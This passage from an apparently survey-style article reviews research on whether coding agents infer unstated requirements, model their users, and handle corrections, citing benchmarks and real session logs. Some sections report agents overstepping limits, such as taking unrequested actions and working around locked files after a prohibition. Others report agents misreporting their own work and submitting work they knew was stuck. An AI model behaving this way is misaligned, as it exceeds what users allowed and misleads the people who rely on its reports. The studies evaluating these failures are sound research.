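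Liu and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what a project needs. An agent achieves what they call outcome alignment if its work meets all the true requirements before the user has stated them all. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and the agent can discover all five from the project's code, its records or experiments. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

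If the agent's work fails, the simulated user is told of one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, and complains about it. The agent can submit up to four times. It can also ask questions, but the simulated user often has to reply that he doesn't know.

The researchers ran each model in three ways. In the first, they told it to carry out the instruction literally and infer nothing more. In the second, they told it to treat the user's messages as evidence and investigate. In the third, they used the second prompt again but gave the model a complete specification. The table shows how often four of the 12 models met all five requirements.

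| | Literal, first submission | Investigating, first submission | Investigating, by the fourth | Complete specification, first submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

Investigating clearly helps, but these models still miss something most of the time, even when the project contains the answer. Having some of them write a plan before making changes did not raise the share of complete successes.

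The results depend on who decides what the true requirements are. An AI system drafted the tasks, human experts reviewed them, and together they set one correct behaviour for each requirement. Setting a single correct behaviour seems safe for double charges, but a reasonable owner might disagree with the choice in some of the research tasks, which have requirements about things like controls and budgets. Models also did much worse on those tasks. The main results don't include human programmers, who would surely miss some requirements too.

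### Reading too much into a request

An agent that looks past the words of a request may do things nobody wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer what it is allowed to do. The researchers tested this with harmless tasks, such as tidying up a project. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never took unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that statement. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the statement rather than working out the limits from the task.

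In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a model playing the user. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. In another, the agent's login failed while a colleague's password was in a nearby file. In the third, a file the agent needed to edit was locked.

On average, the three models hardly overstepped, scoring about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. But Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. It also kept working around locked files after the project's CLAUDE.md prohibited this, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely.

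Kimi K3 was also among the best at inferring unstated requirements in TiGanEval, far ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra. The two studies don't show a simple trade-off between inferring what users want and staying within limits, because Terra got around locked files more often than Kimi before the prohibition.

A programmer can usually avoid the conflict by distinguishing what the result must do from what she is allowed to change. She can infer that retries must not charge anyone twice, and move the line that creates `request_id`, because both are part of the job she was given. The function that issues refunds may have the same fault, and she should mention that, but nobody has asked her to change the function. A wrong guess about permission can also do harm that is hard to undo, so by the rule above it is worth asking.

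### Inferring or noticing

Inferring what someone wants seems to be a separate skill from noticing that you don't know. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 14 points higher than Kimi K3 on HiL-Bench, where an agent has to notice gaps and ask about them. On TiGanEval, where an agent has to infer what the user wants, GLM succeeds half as often as Kimi on the first submission, although it does slightly better than Kimi when the specification is complete.

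The models of 2025 and early 2026 were plainly worse at noticing when they needed to ask than at asking useful questions. They asked useful questions when a prompt required it, but rarely asked when it was optional. Trinh and colleagues found that GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs without any sign of doubt. By contrast, in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

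Many failures that look like poor inference also begin with a lack of doubt. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at TiGanEval. In 25, the agent invented a rule although the project documented a different one, then defended its own version. In 21, a test the agent ran printed the error, but the agent didn't fix it. In another 10, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it. These agents needed to consider that their interpretation could be wrong, which doesn't require a deep understanding of the user.

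The newest models detect gaps in instructions much more often, and their main limit may become inferring what the user wants. In TiGanEval, the leading models had fixed only 45% of the problems a user reported by the time of their next submission, and they never fixed 37%, even though they didn't have to detect these problems themselves. Often they fixed the case the user complained about but missed the general rule behind it, as an agent might refund one customer's second charge without fixing the retry loop that caused it.

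## ToM-SWE, a coding agent with a separate model of its user

In most tests of unclear instructions, the agent has never dealt with the user before, whereas a programmer usually has. After a year with the same colleague, she knows that he reads only the first line of a message, dislikes large changes, and expects tests without asking for them. A user model is a stored description of one person's goals, preferences and constraints. *TOM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent with a user model that a second agent manages.

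Richards and Wessel (2024), in *What You Need is What You Get*, had already tried a simpler approach with an assistant that explains code. For every question, the assistant prompted GPT-3.5 three times, first to list things worth knowing about the user, then to fill in those details from the user's point of view, and finally to write the explanation using them. Fourteen students each used this assistant to study one piece of unfamiliar code and an ordinary assistant to study another, and took a quiz after each.

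Overall, modelling the user made no measurable difference to the quiz scores. It helped the eight students who asked only open questions, such as what a line does. The other six, who sometimes proposed an explanation and asked whether it was right, did worse with the user model, although that could be chance. Their questions already showed what they wanted to know, so a guess about their state of mind added little. The groups are tiny, and Richards and Wessel noticed the two styles only when they read the conversations. They suggested that a later version should remember what it learned about a user between conversations, as ToM-SWE does.

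### One request through the system

ToM-SWE starts from the standard agent of OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, and adds two tools. With `consult_tom`, the coding agent can send a question and the session so far to the second agent, called the ToM agent, and get advice back. With `update_memory`, it tells the ToM agent that a session is over and ready to be processed. The ToM agent keeps its memory in three layers. For the colleague who wanted retries, they might look like this:

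| Layer | Contents | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw sessions | The full history of each session | The conversation in March about retries in the payment client |
| Session profiles | His intent, mood and preferences in each session | "Wants fewer failed checkouts. Customers must never pay twice." |
| Overall profile | Patterns across all sessions | "Likes short messages and small changes. Answers one question, before work starts." |

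Suppose he now writes "make subscription renewals retry too". The coding agent calls `consult_tom` and asks what he expects from retries. The ToM agent already has the overall profile in its context window. It can also search or read the other two layers, with a default limit of three such steps. It searches for "retry", finds the session profile from March, and replies:

```
Use one identifier for all attempts at the same renewal.
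Test the case where the provider's reply gets lost.
If you have a question, ask it now, and ask only one.
Confidence: 0.9
```

The coding agent adds this advice to its context and starts work. If the colleague complains that the coding agent has reformatted a whole file, the ToM agent will afterwards record the complaint in a new session profile and may add it to the overall profile.

The coding agent never has to read the old sessions. Zhou and colleagues wanted it to concentrate on the code, and wanted to be able to improve each agent separately. Claude Code's notes also have several layers, but the model that writes the code must notice when a line in an index matters. In ToM-SWE, the coding agent only has to decide to consult the ToM agent.

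The memory covers only the person who types the requests. If the payment client's author once told the agent about the bank that blocks cards, her remark is in her profile, so the agent won't see it when her colleague asks for more attempts. The system also doesn't model the reviewer or whoever wrote the old code.

### A benchmark with impatient users

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark in which the agent and the user have worked together before. They collected 453 sessions between developers and coding agents on OpenHands, with the developers' consent, and derived 15 developer profiles from them. Each profile combines a communication style with a set of coding preferences, such as descriptive branch names or tests written before the code. The preferences come from 75 practices that recurred in the sessions. Each profile also comes with a history of 20 sessions by the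 same developer. GPT-5 rewrote the developer's messages in this history to match the profile more closely, for instance by shortening long messages if the developer was supposed to be brief.

They then paired the profiles with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A user simulator, also GPT-5, turns each issue into a casual opening request and plays the developer from then on. Some of these users are easy to work with. Others reply in under 15 words, answer only the first question, or refuse all questions once work has begun. An issue counts as resolved if the agent's code passes the original hidden tests.

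Zhou and colleagues also ran the system on Ambig-SWE, whose shortened issues come without any history. With Claude Sonnet 4 in both roles, the resolve rates were:

| | Ambig-SWE | Benchmark with user histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain OpenHands agent | 51.9% | 18.1% |
| With the ToM agent | 63.4% | 59.7% |

(The introduction to *TOM-SWE* gives 13.5% and 57.4% for the second benchmark, which is a slightly larger gap.)

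The simulated users also rated the agents from 1 to 5. The plain agent averaged 2.57, and the one with the ToM agent averaged 3.62. These ratings partly reflect how polite the agent was, because users gave a high rating to 21.5% of failed attempts with the ToM agent, compared with 8.8% for the plain agent. One user praised an agent for asking for all the key details up front, even though it hadn't fixed the bug in Django, a web framework. A human colleague might also be pleased with a polite agent whose code has a serious bug, such as a retry loop that charges customers twice.

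### Searching the history, or doing both jobs at once

The plain agent didn't use the old sessions, so it may have scored low only because it lacked information. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a third agent, which had no partner but could search the raw sessions itself. It did worse than the agent with a partner on every coding model they tried. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did worse even than the plain agent, with a resolve rate of 14.4% compared with 18.7%.

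That last result may overstate the ToM agent's advantage, because the ToM agent always ran on Claude Sonnet 4. When the coding agent ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two-agent system had help from a stronger model and the searching agent didn't. In the fairer comparison, where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, searching the history raised the users' average rating to 3.09, about half the improvement the ToM agent brought.

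The searching agent also used a fairly crude search, which ranked old sessions by the words they shared with its query and retrieved the top three. The ToM agent used the same kind of search, but it could also search the profiles and had the overall profile from the start.

In a pilot on 100 tasks, a single agent that did both the coding and the user modelling resolved about 27%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 36%, so the single agent may have been hardly better than the plain one, though it was clearly worse than the pair.

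The quality of the second model matters too. On another 100 tasks, Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in the ToM role with GPT-5 nano, a very small model, and the system resolved 38%. Consulting GPT-5 nano cost about two cents a session, compared with about 17 cents for Claude Sonnet 4 and $1.08 for the coding itself. The result suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from keeping old conversations out of the coding agent's context, because a small model should have done that nearly as well as a large one.

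### Why the ToM agent raised the resolve rate

The hidden tests check whether a Python program behaves correctly. They can't detect whether the agent chose the right branch name or wrote a good commit message, and a preference for a particular JavaScript tool is irrelevant to all 500 issues. So knowing most of the coding preferences in the profiles can't turn a failure into a success.

The profiles' information about how a user communicates can help an agent get missing details from the user simulator, which has the complete issue and the hints that SWE-bench supplies with it. If the agent knows that a user will answer only one question, and only at the beginning, it can ask for the most important missing fact then. An agent that starts work and asks three questions halfway through may get no answer. A good part of the rise from 18.1% to 59.7% could therefore come from skill at getting information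 out of the simulator.

Programmers need that skill too, and learning how a particular person answers questions is a modest kind of theory of mind. But it is different from inferring, without being told, that customers must not pay twice. A real colleague may also not know the missing fact, whereas the simulated user always has it written down. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) that agents tend to look better when tested with simulated users than with real people.

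The result on Ambig-SWE also suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. The ToM agent added 11.5 percentage points there even though it had no earlier sessions to remember. This gain must come from a second look at the current request, which any additional reviewer might have provided.

The histories make the ToM agent's task easier than it would be with real users, because GPT-5 rewrote the messages to fit a profile that the agent then had to infer. Real users are less consistent. They might ask for tests one day and skip them another because a customer is waiting.

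Some of the researchers work at All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. They probably set up the plain agent competently, since it is their own product, but they also have an interest in showing that an extension improves it. Another reason for caution is that the models tested date from 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at noticing when to ask than the models of early 2026 were, so it may gain less from a partner agent that reminds it to.

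PersonaCodeBench, by Wang and colleagues, would test more directly whether a user model helps an agent do what a particular person wants, because an agent can't pass it by getting a reluctant user to explain the issue and then ignoring how he wants the work done.

### Three weeks with 17 developers

Zhou and colleagues also had 17 developers who already used OpenHands try the ToM agent in their regular work for three weeks. The agent made 174 suggestions in 209 sessions. The developers accepted 74.1% unchanged and another 12.1% with modifications, for a total of 86.2%. The acceptance rate was highest, at 92%, for questions about understanding code.

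This is better evidence than the benchmark that the advice makes sense to the people it describes. One participant said it helped him write out rules that were already in his earlier conversations. But there was no control group, so we don't know how often the same developers would have accepted suggestions from a model that knew nothing about them. The suggestions that Zhou and colleagues single out as useful include adding a test for a new function and keeping the edit small, which most programmers would usually agree to. The developers also judged suggestions rather than finished code, so the 86% acceptance rate doesn't show that their programs got better or that they saved time.

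The ToM agent did well when a request was somewhat vague but came with technical context, and much worse when a developer asked for a suggestion without giving any context. Its confidence was usually 90% to 95% for suggestions that developers accepted and often lower, around 70%, for those they rejected. Its confidence therefore gave some indication of when it was guessing, and it could have asked a question when its confidence was low instead of falling back on generic advice.

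### Does it have to be the right person's profile?

If a user model helps because it describes the user, a model of someone else should help less. Huang, Du and Lan (2026) tested this in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, using newer language models and the records of 13 real developers. They had a model distil each developer's past sessions into a page of guidance on how that person likes to work, which they added to the agent's prompt. The agent then redid other sessions by the same developer, with a user simulator giving feedback, and a judge model scored the results out of 100.

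| Guidance in the prompt | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 65.27 |
| The developer's own profile | 67.64 |
| Another developer's profile | 67.75 |
| General guidance drawn from all 13 developers | 68.38 |

Only the general guidance was significantly better than none. A stranger's profile did as well as the developer's own, and none of the profiles reduced how often the simulated developer had to follow up.

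Two doctoral students checked 91 statements in the profiles against the original sessions and found at least weak support for about 87%. A profile can evidently be accurate and still make no difference to the work, because a typical developer mostly wants what any other developer wants. This would also explain why people in the field study liked being told to add tests.

Personal profiles did seem to help when the developer had at least six earlier sessions on related work, scoring about nine points above a stranger's profile and six above the general guidance. This result comes from only 12 tasks, but it is plausible. An agent could learn a good deal about what a developer means by a retry from six sessions on payments, but might learn only that he is brief from six sessions on unrelated work.

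The study doesn't refute ToM-SWE, because a fixed page in the prompt is less flexible than an agent that can look things up and answer a specific question. But the study's simulated users, unlike those in ToM-SWE's benchmark, didn't penalize badly timed questions, and the advantage of knowing the individual user mostly disappeared.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's history for a narrower purpose, deciding when to check with her, and the history may be better suited to this. The agent learns from which commands she approves or rejects and how she corrects its plans. It then works more freely on the kinds of task where she has come to trust it, and checks with her more often on others. Developers differ in how much they are willing to delegate, so the agent can't learn this developer's preference from a general rule.

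### More context or better-prepared context

The ToM agent built its user profiles from the raw sessions, so those sessions contained all of its information about the user. Letting the coding agent search them helped it much less than a few sentences of advice from the ToM agent did. This suggests that giving an agent access to the chat archive is not enough for it to understand its colleagues.

The advice is also just text in the context window, and neither agent's weights changed, so this result isn't evidence against context itself. In the main comparison, the same model played both roles, so Claude Sonnet 4 could already work out what the user was like. It apparently did this much more reliably when it had no other task. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly in the inspection game, where it predicted the employer's move usefully only after the prompt made it stop and make a prediction.

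Even well-chosen context may not change what an agent does. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected cases from real coding sessions in which a user had corrected an agent, for example by telling it to delete temporary files before finishing. The study then gave six models 19 new tasks, where such corrections applied at 29 points, and varied how the models could find out about them.

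| What the agent had | Corrections followed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| The written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the written rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The agents broke nearly half the rules even when they could see all of them. Picking out the relevant rules made no difference, so the agents weren't overlooking them in a long list. Some repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. A better description of the user wouldn't fix this, because the problem is stating a belief without acting on it.

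Other experiments found that agents follow written conventions almost perfectly. *TellOnce* probably got a different result because it drew its tasks from corrections that agents had already disregarded, which are likely to be the hard ones. Unsurprisingly, checking for violations and sending the work back reduces them. Human teams do this too, since even a programmer who knows the rules has tests and a reviewer. ToM-SWE gives its advice before the work, and the coding agent can still fail to follow it.

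### The cost to the person described

ToM-SWE's memory holds a detailed record of a person at work. It keeps complete sessions, and its analysis labels individual messages with moods such as "frustrated", "confused" and "overwhelmed". This information may help an agent decide when to stop asking questions. It would also interest a manager who wants to know which developers are struggling.

Zhou and colleagues recognise the danger. They removed names and other identifying details from the sessions they collected, recommend asking users for consent, and say the ToM agent isn't meant for psychological profiling. But the web page for their software package, *TOM-SWE*, lists "LLM-powered psychological insights" as a feature, and one of the package's commands analyses all users at once. The abstract of the *TOM-SWE* paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says the system preserves privacy.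 The argument is that a company could run the ToM agent on the developer's own computer, so that only its advice reaches the coding agent. But the package's example configuration uses Claude Sonnet 4, which runs on remote servers.

Hiding the file may not keep its contents private. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, showed that an outsider who deals with a personalised agent can infer private facts about its user from the agent's choices, without seeing the stored data. Users may also know less about the file than they think. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports that specific questions got around 20% more stored information from commercial agents than their memory pages or general questions did.

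Part of this risk comes from the same memory that makes an agent more helpful. In simulated conversations with a support agent, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that consulting memory improved the answers but also let a reader infer more about the user, an effect that grew with every session. A short instruction not to mention or presuppose personal details removed nearly all of the additional leakage with little loss of quality. A coding agent could follow the same instruction when writing commit messages and comments, which other people read. The instruction would not stop an employer from opening the profile itself, and Huang, Du and Lan say developers' profiles should never be used that way.

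## What recorded sessions with real developers show

The three-week trial of ToM-SWE involved only 17 developers. Some developers publish their conversations with coding agents along with their code, which provides much larger records of ordinary work. These records show how often people correct an agent, and sometimes why.

### How SWE-chat collects sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed of these collections, which comes from developers who use a logging tool made by Entire.io. The tool saves each session next to the project's code, links it to the changes the developer then commits (adds to the project's history), and tracks which of the committed lines the agent wrote.

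By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in more than 700 public projects. It contained 229,000 prompts (messages from a user) and two million tool calls. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own project.

These users are early adopters who work in public, so the results may not hold inside companies. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) compared SWE-chat with 4,782 sessions by engineers using JetBrains code editors and found a visibly different mix of requests. They concluded that measurements from one product don't carry over to another.

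Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the sessions because there was too much for people to read. Two people first labelled 100 examples for each question, and the researchers tested several models against those labels. To detect when users push back, they chose a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, because the task requires reading everything in the session before each prompt and the most accurate model cost much more. The pushback figures are rough, since the model agreed with the human labels on 79% of prompts, while the two people agreed with each other on 94%.

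### Constant corrections and mostly successful sessions

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or about half if we include the times they interrupted the agent while it was working. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users deleted about 30% of the code, and the agents replaced most of the rest. Even so, another language model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100.

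These figures are consistent because pushback is a reaction to one reply, while the success score covers the whole session and depends heavily on how it ended. Sessions average nearly 13 prompts, so a user can correct the agent six times and still finish with what she wanted. Some of the deleted code, such as temporary scripts for finding bugs, had probably served its purpose. Deleted code had rarely just moved elsewhere. In 92 of the 100 deletions that the researchers checked, the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

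The success figure also overstates how well the sessions went. According to the scoring instructions, a session with 50 to 69 points has a significant part unfinished or a known defect. The collection also excludes sessions in which the user gave up and threw away everything the agent did, because they produced no commit. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average score would be 58.6 instead of 73.2.

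Some failures don't show up even in a complete record. If the colleague who asked for retries approves the loop that charges people twice, his session will contain no pushback and count as a success.

### How much of the pushback comes from misunderstanding

SWE-chat divides pushback into rejections ("undo that"), failure reports ("it's still crashing") and corrections. The corrections are the most relevant to whether agents understand people, but the instructions for the labelling model put three different things under that name:

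| What the user does | Example in the instructions |
| --- | --- |
| Corrects a misunderstanding | "I said X not Y" |
| Supplies a missing fact | "actually the API uses POST not GET" |
| Changes her mind | "on second thought, skip the tests" |

A user may correct an agent that understood her request perfectly, either because the agent didn't know about POST or because she changed her mind. The labels therefore can't show how many corrections came from a misread intention. A misread intention may also cause a problem that the user reports as a failure, such as double charges.

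The recorded sessions include clear cases of agents failing to do what was asked and of users changing their minds. One user asked for an update to a README file, the text that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Another user asked the agent to hide a command and later decided to remove it entirely, which no agent could have foreseen. Users seem to change their overall goal fairly rarely, since this was their dominant behaviour in only about 5% to 8% of sessions. Smaller changes of direction may be more common.

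Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the share of breakdowns that misunderstanding causes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They combined 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had published using another tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 searched these sessions for breakdowns that the developer visibly objected to, and a second pass discarded nearly half of its findings as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

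| What went wrong | Share of breakdowns |
| --- | --- |
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| It ran a malformed command | 3% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because a breakdown can have several labels.)

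Misread intentions contribute to roughly a quarter of the breakdowns that developers complained about. In one, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In another, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

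In 44% of these misreadings, the request left out something important. Those cases make up about 12% of all breakdowns, and a human programmer would have misread some of those requests too.

The largest group of breakdowns has little to do with inferring what developers want, because they had already said what they wanted. *TellOnce* shows the same gap between knowing a rule and following it. Tang and colleagues attribute 36% of breakdowns to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction, and only 4% to it losing track of something from earlier in the conversation. Better memory within a session would therefore prevent few of these breakdowns. It is harder to say how many would disappear if agents knew what a team had never written down, because chat logs can't contain that knowledge. GPT-5.4 couldn't determine the cause of 27% of the breakdowns, and it agreed with the experts about causes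 only 72% of the time.

An earlier study by much the same team helps show how often misunderstandings occur per message. For Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, the material was 11,579 chat sessions in the code editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with 74,998 messages from 899 developers. Unlike SWE-chat, it separates objections to a misunderstanding from most other follow-ups:

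- 24% of messages reported that something was broken.
- 25% adjusted or refined existing code, often because the developer's requirements had changed.
- 7% redirected the assistant because its code ran but missed what the developer wanted.

Even the 7% includes some disregarded instructions. One developer asked why the assistant wasn't following his file of preferences, for example.

The later study's stricter method gives a lower figure. It found about 13 breakdowns per 100 messages in code editors and five in command-line tools such as Claude Code. Multiplying these rates by the share of breakdowns that were misreadings gives about four misreadings per 100 messages in editors and one in command-line tools. These rates are far below SWE-chat's 46%, partly because the stricter method counts repeated complaints about the same problem once and leaves out changes of mind. The two studies by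 Tang and colleagues share much of their data, so they don't confirm each other independently. Still, a reasonable estimate is that between one and seven messages in 100 object to a misreading. This estimate excludes misreadings that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed by hand without mentioning them.

Only 6% of the messages in the editor study were requests for something entirely new. Developers mostly started with a partial request and worked out the rest as they saw results, so many of their follow-up messages contained requests they had not yet thought of when the work began.

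Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share of breakdowns involving a misread intention did not change significantly within either editors or command-line tools. Agents seem to have become better at avoiding misreadings at about the same pace as they improved in general.

It would help to know how often human programmers misread their colleagues, but no comparable record of their conversations seems to exist. Projects keep code reviews, which record objections to finished work but usually not the conversations in which a programmer learned what somebody wanted. Even with such a record, the numbers would be hard to compare. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 20 seconds, so its users often correct first attempts that a programmer would have discarded before showing them to anyone.

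### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of the turns in SWE-chat, less often than users interrupted it (4.5%). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in 500,000 sessions, Claude Code instead stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues call the difference between the two findings surprising but don't explain it.

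Part of the explanation may be that the studies count different things. The example of a clarification in SWE-chat is a call to a tool named AskUserQuestion, which presents the user with a list of options. If only such calls count, the study misses every question that Claude Code writes as ordinary text at the end of a reply. Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn had ended, which would catch those questions too. Its most common reasons for stopping were:

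| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Asking for a password shows no insight into the user. Only the 13% clearly resemble the question about bank transfers that a programmer would ask, although offering a choice can serve the same purpose.

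The users and dates also differ. Anthropic's data comes from all kinds of Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat covers open-source developers from January to September 2026. Anthropic also warns that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents a plan before changing anything, may affect how often it stops. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much each difference matters.

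A rate of 3% may not be too low, since many prompts, such as "commit this", leave nothing to ask about. When users wanted code written or changed, agents in SWE-chat stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns. Neither study checked whether the questions came at the right moments, which the tests of when to ask try to measure. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks but acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

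People in Anthropic's study interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and to change their requirements in only 5%. If ordinary pushback were similar, changes of mind would explain little of it. But someone who has a new idea can wait for the agent to finish, so interruptions probably understate how often people change their minds.

### How much correction each model needs

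Models can't be compared fairly using recorded sessions, because each model worked for different people on different tasks. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore turned 109 sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, into tasks that any agent can attempt. Each task starts with the user's original request and the project in its original state. A simulator then plays the user. It has the user's later requests and what prompted them, and it sends a message only when something similar happens.

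The researchers count how often the simulated user has to correct the agent:

```
user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges
```

In an explicit correction, the developer says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. In a nudge, the developer only hints at this, for example by asking a sceptical question. The table ranks the seven models from least to most correction needed.

| | User correction per task | Tasks solved |
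| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 63% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.53 | 55% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.54 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.59 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.76 | 48% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 2.17 | 40% |

Models that solved more tasks generally needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92, which is unsurprising because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The measure counts bugs and misread requests alike, so it shows how much work an agent makes for its user rather than how well it understands them. The middle of the ranking is slightly more informative, because the GLM models needed a little less correction than GPT-5.5 although they solved fewer tasks, but the differences are too small to conclude much from.

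### How closely simulated users match real ones

The ranking depends on whether the simulated developers behave like the real ones. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and asked which user was real. The four people picked the simulator 46% of the time, so they did little better than guessing.

But a simulated user can seem human without saying what a particular developer would have said. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested this more directly in *SWE-WhatIf*, using 89 recorded sessions. At each point where the real user had replied, a simulator wrote its own reply, and a language model rated how similar the two were in content and style. SWE-Together's simulator scored 51.3 out of 100, and 40.4 when it had to write three replies in a row without seeing the real ones.

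They also built their own simulator. It works from a list of what the real user wanted, how he judged whether he had got it, and what led him to raise each point. For example, if the real user objected because the agent committed code too early, the simulator objects only if the new agent also commits too early. It scored 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row, so it was only somewhat closer to the real users.

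The two simulators differed more in the mistakes they made. In 96% of its replays, SWE-Together's simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in. The new simulator did so in 6%, but in about half of its replays it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

Kim and colleagues then ran two versions of the same agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. If a simulated user is realistic, the agent that avoids those actions should look better, because it finishes the work with fewer complaints. That agent won 66% of the comparisons with the new simulator and 56% with SWE-Together's, though the 56% could be due to chance.

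This casts some doubt on the correction counts in *SWE-Together*, because a simulated user who rarely objects makes every agent look easier to work with and may hide differences between models. But Kim and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. They also ran both simulators on GPT-5.6 Luna, and SWE-Together's simulator might do better with another model.

They also used their simulator to compare five newer models on 58 tasks, with a score that rewards finishing more of the work with fewer messages from the user. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but the ranking varied with how the user revealed what he wanted. GPT-6 Sol was best on the 35 tasks where none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the work. On the 23 tasks where some did, such as a request prompted by a failing test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was best and GPT-6 Sol came fourth. Each model attempted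 each task only once, so these rankings could easily change. Still, they suggest that an agent can be good at carrying out a complete request but less good at working with someone who decides what he wants along the way.

Kim and colleagues had 16 developers judge simulations of themselves, which they are better placed to do than anyone else. After reading replays of their own sessions, the developers said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not. Several found the replies too formal or wordy, and three said the simulator kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

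## CooperBench, where two coding agents share a codebase

In recorded sessions, the agent mostly has to understand the person typing the requests. A programmer also has to keep track of what other programmers are doing. If she is adding retries to `charge` while Sam adds a currency to it, she needs some idea of what his version will look like, or the two changes won't work together.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests this by giving two coding agents related features to write in the same project. The agents can message each other at any time, so neither has to guess what the other is doing. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and a good model can often write them alone. If a pair still fails, missing information or a lack of coding skill is a less likely cause.

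The partner is another copy of the same model, though, and a human colleague might behave differently, for example by repeating a question that got no answer. Khatua and colleagues theorise that working with people takes the same basic abilities, but they didn't test that.

### Two features in one function

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The researchers started from real pull requests and wrote further features that developers might want at the same time. In one task, both agents change the code that converts images for storage. One agent makes the images editable while the other adds backups. For each group of features, the researchers wrote one version of the program with all of them, which proves that the features are compatible. But in 77% of the tasks, the separately written solutions conflict.

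Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the project. Messages from the partner appear automatically in its next prompt. When both have finished, the evaluators merge their changes and run the tests for both features. If an ordinary merge fails, they try keeping both agents' lines, and then use a small model trained to clean up trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if both features work.

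One task comes from Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. Its `groupby` filter can, for example, group a list of users by city. One agent had to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values, and the other a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Simplified, the correct result starts like this:

```
def groupby(value, attribute, default=None,
            case_sensitive=False,   # first agent's feature
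            reverse=False):         # second agent's feature
```

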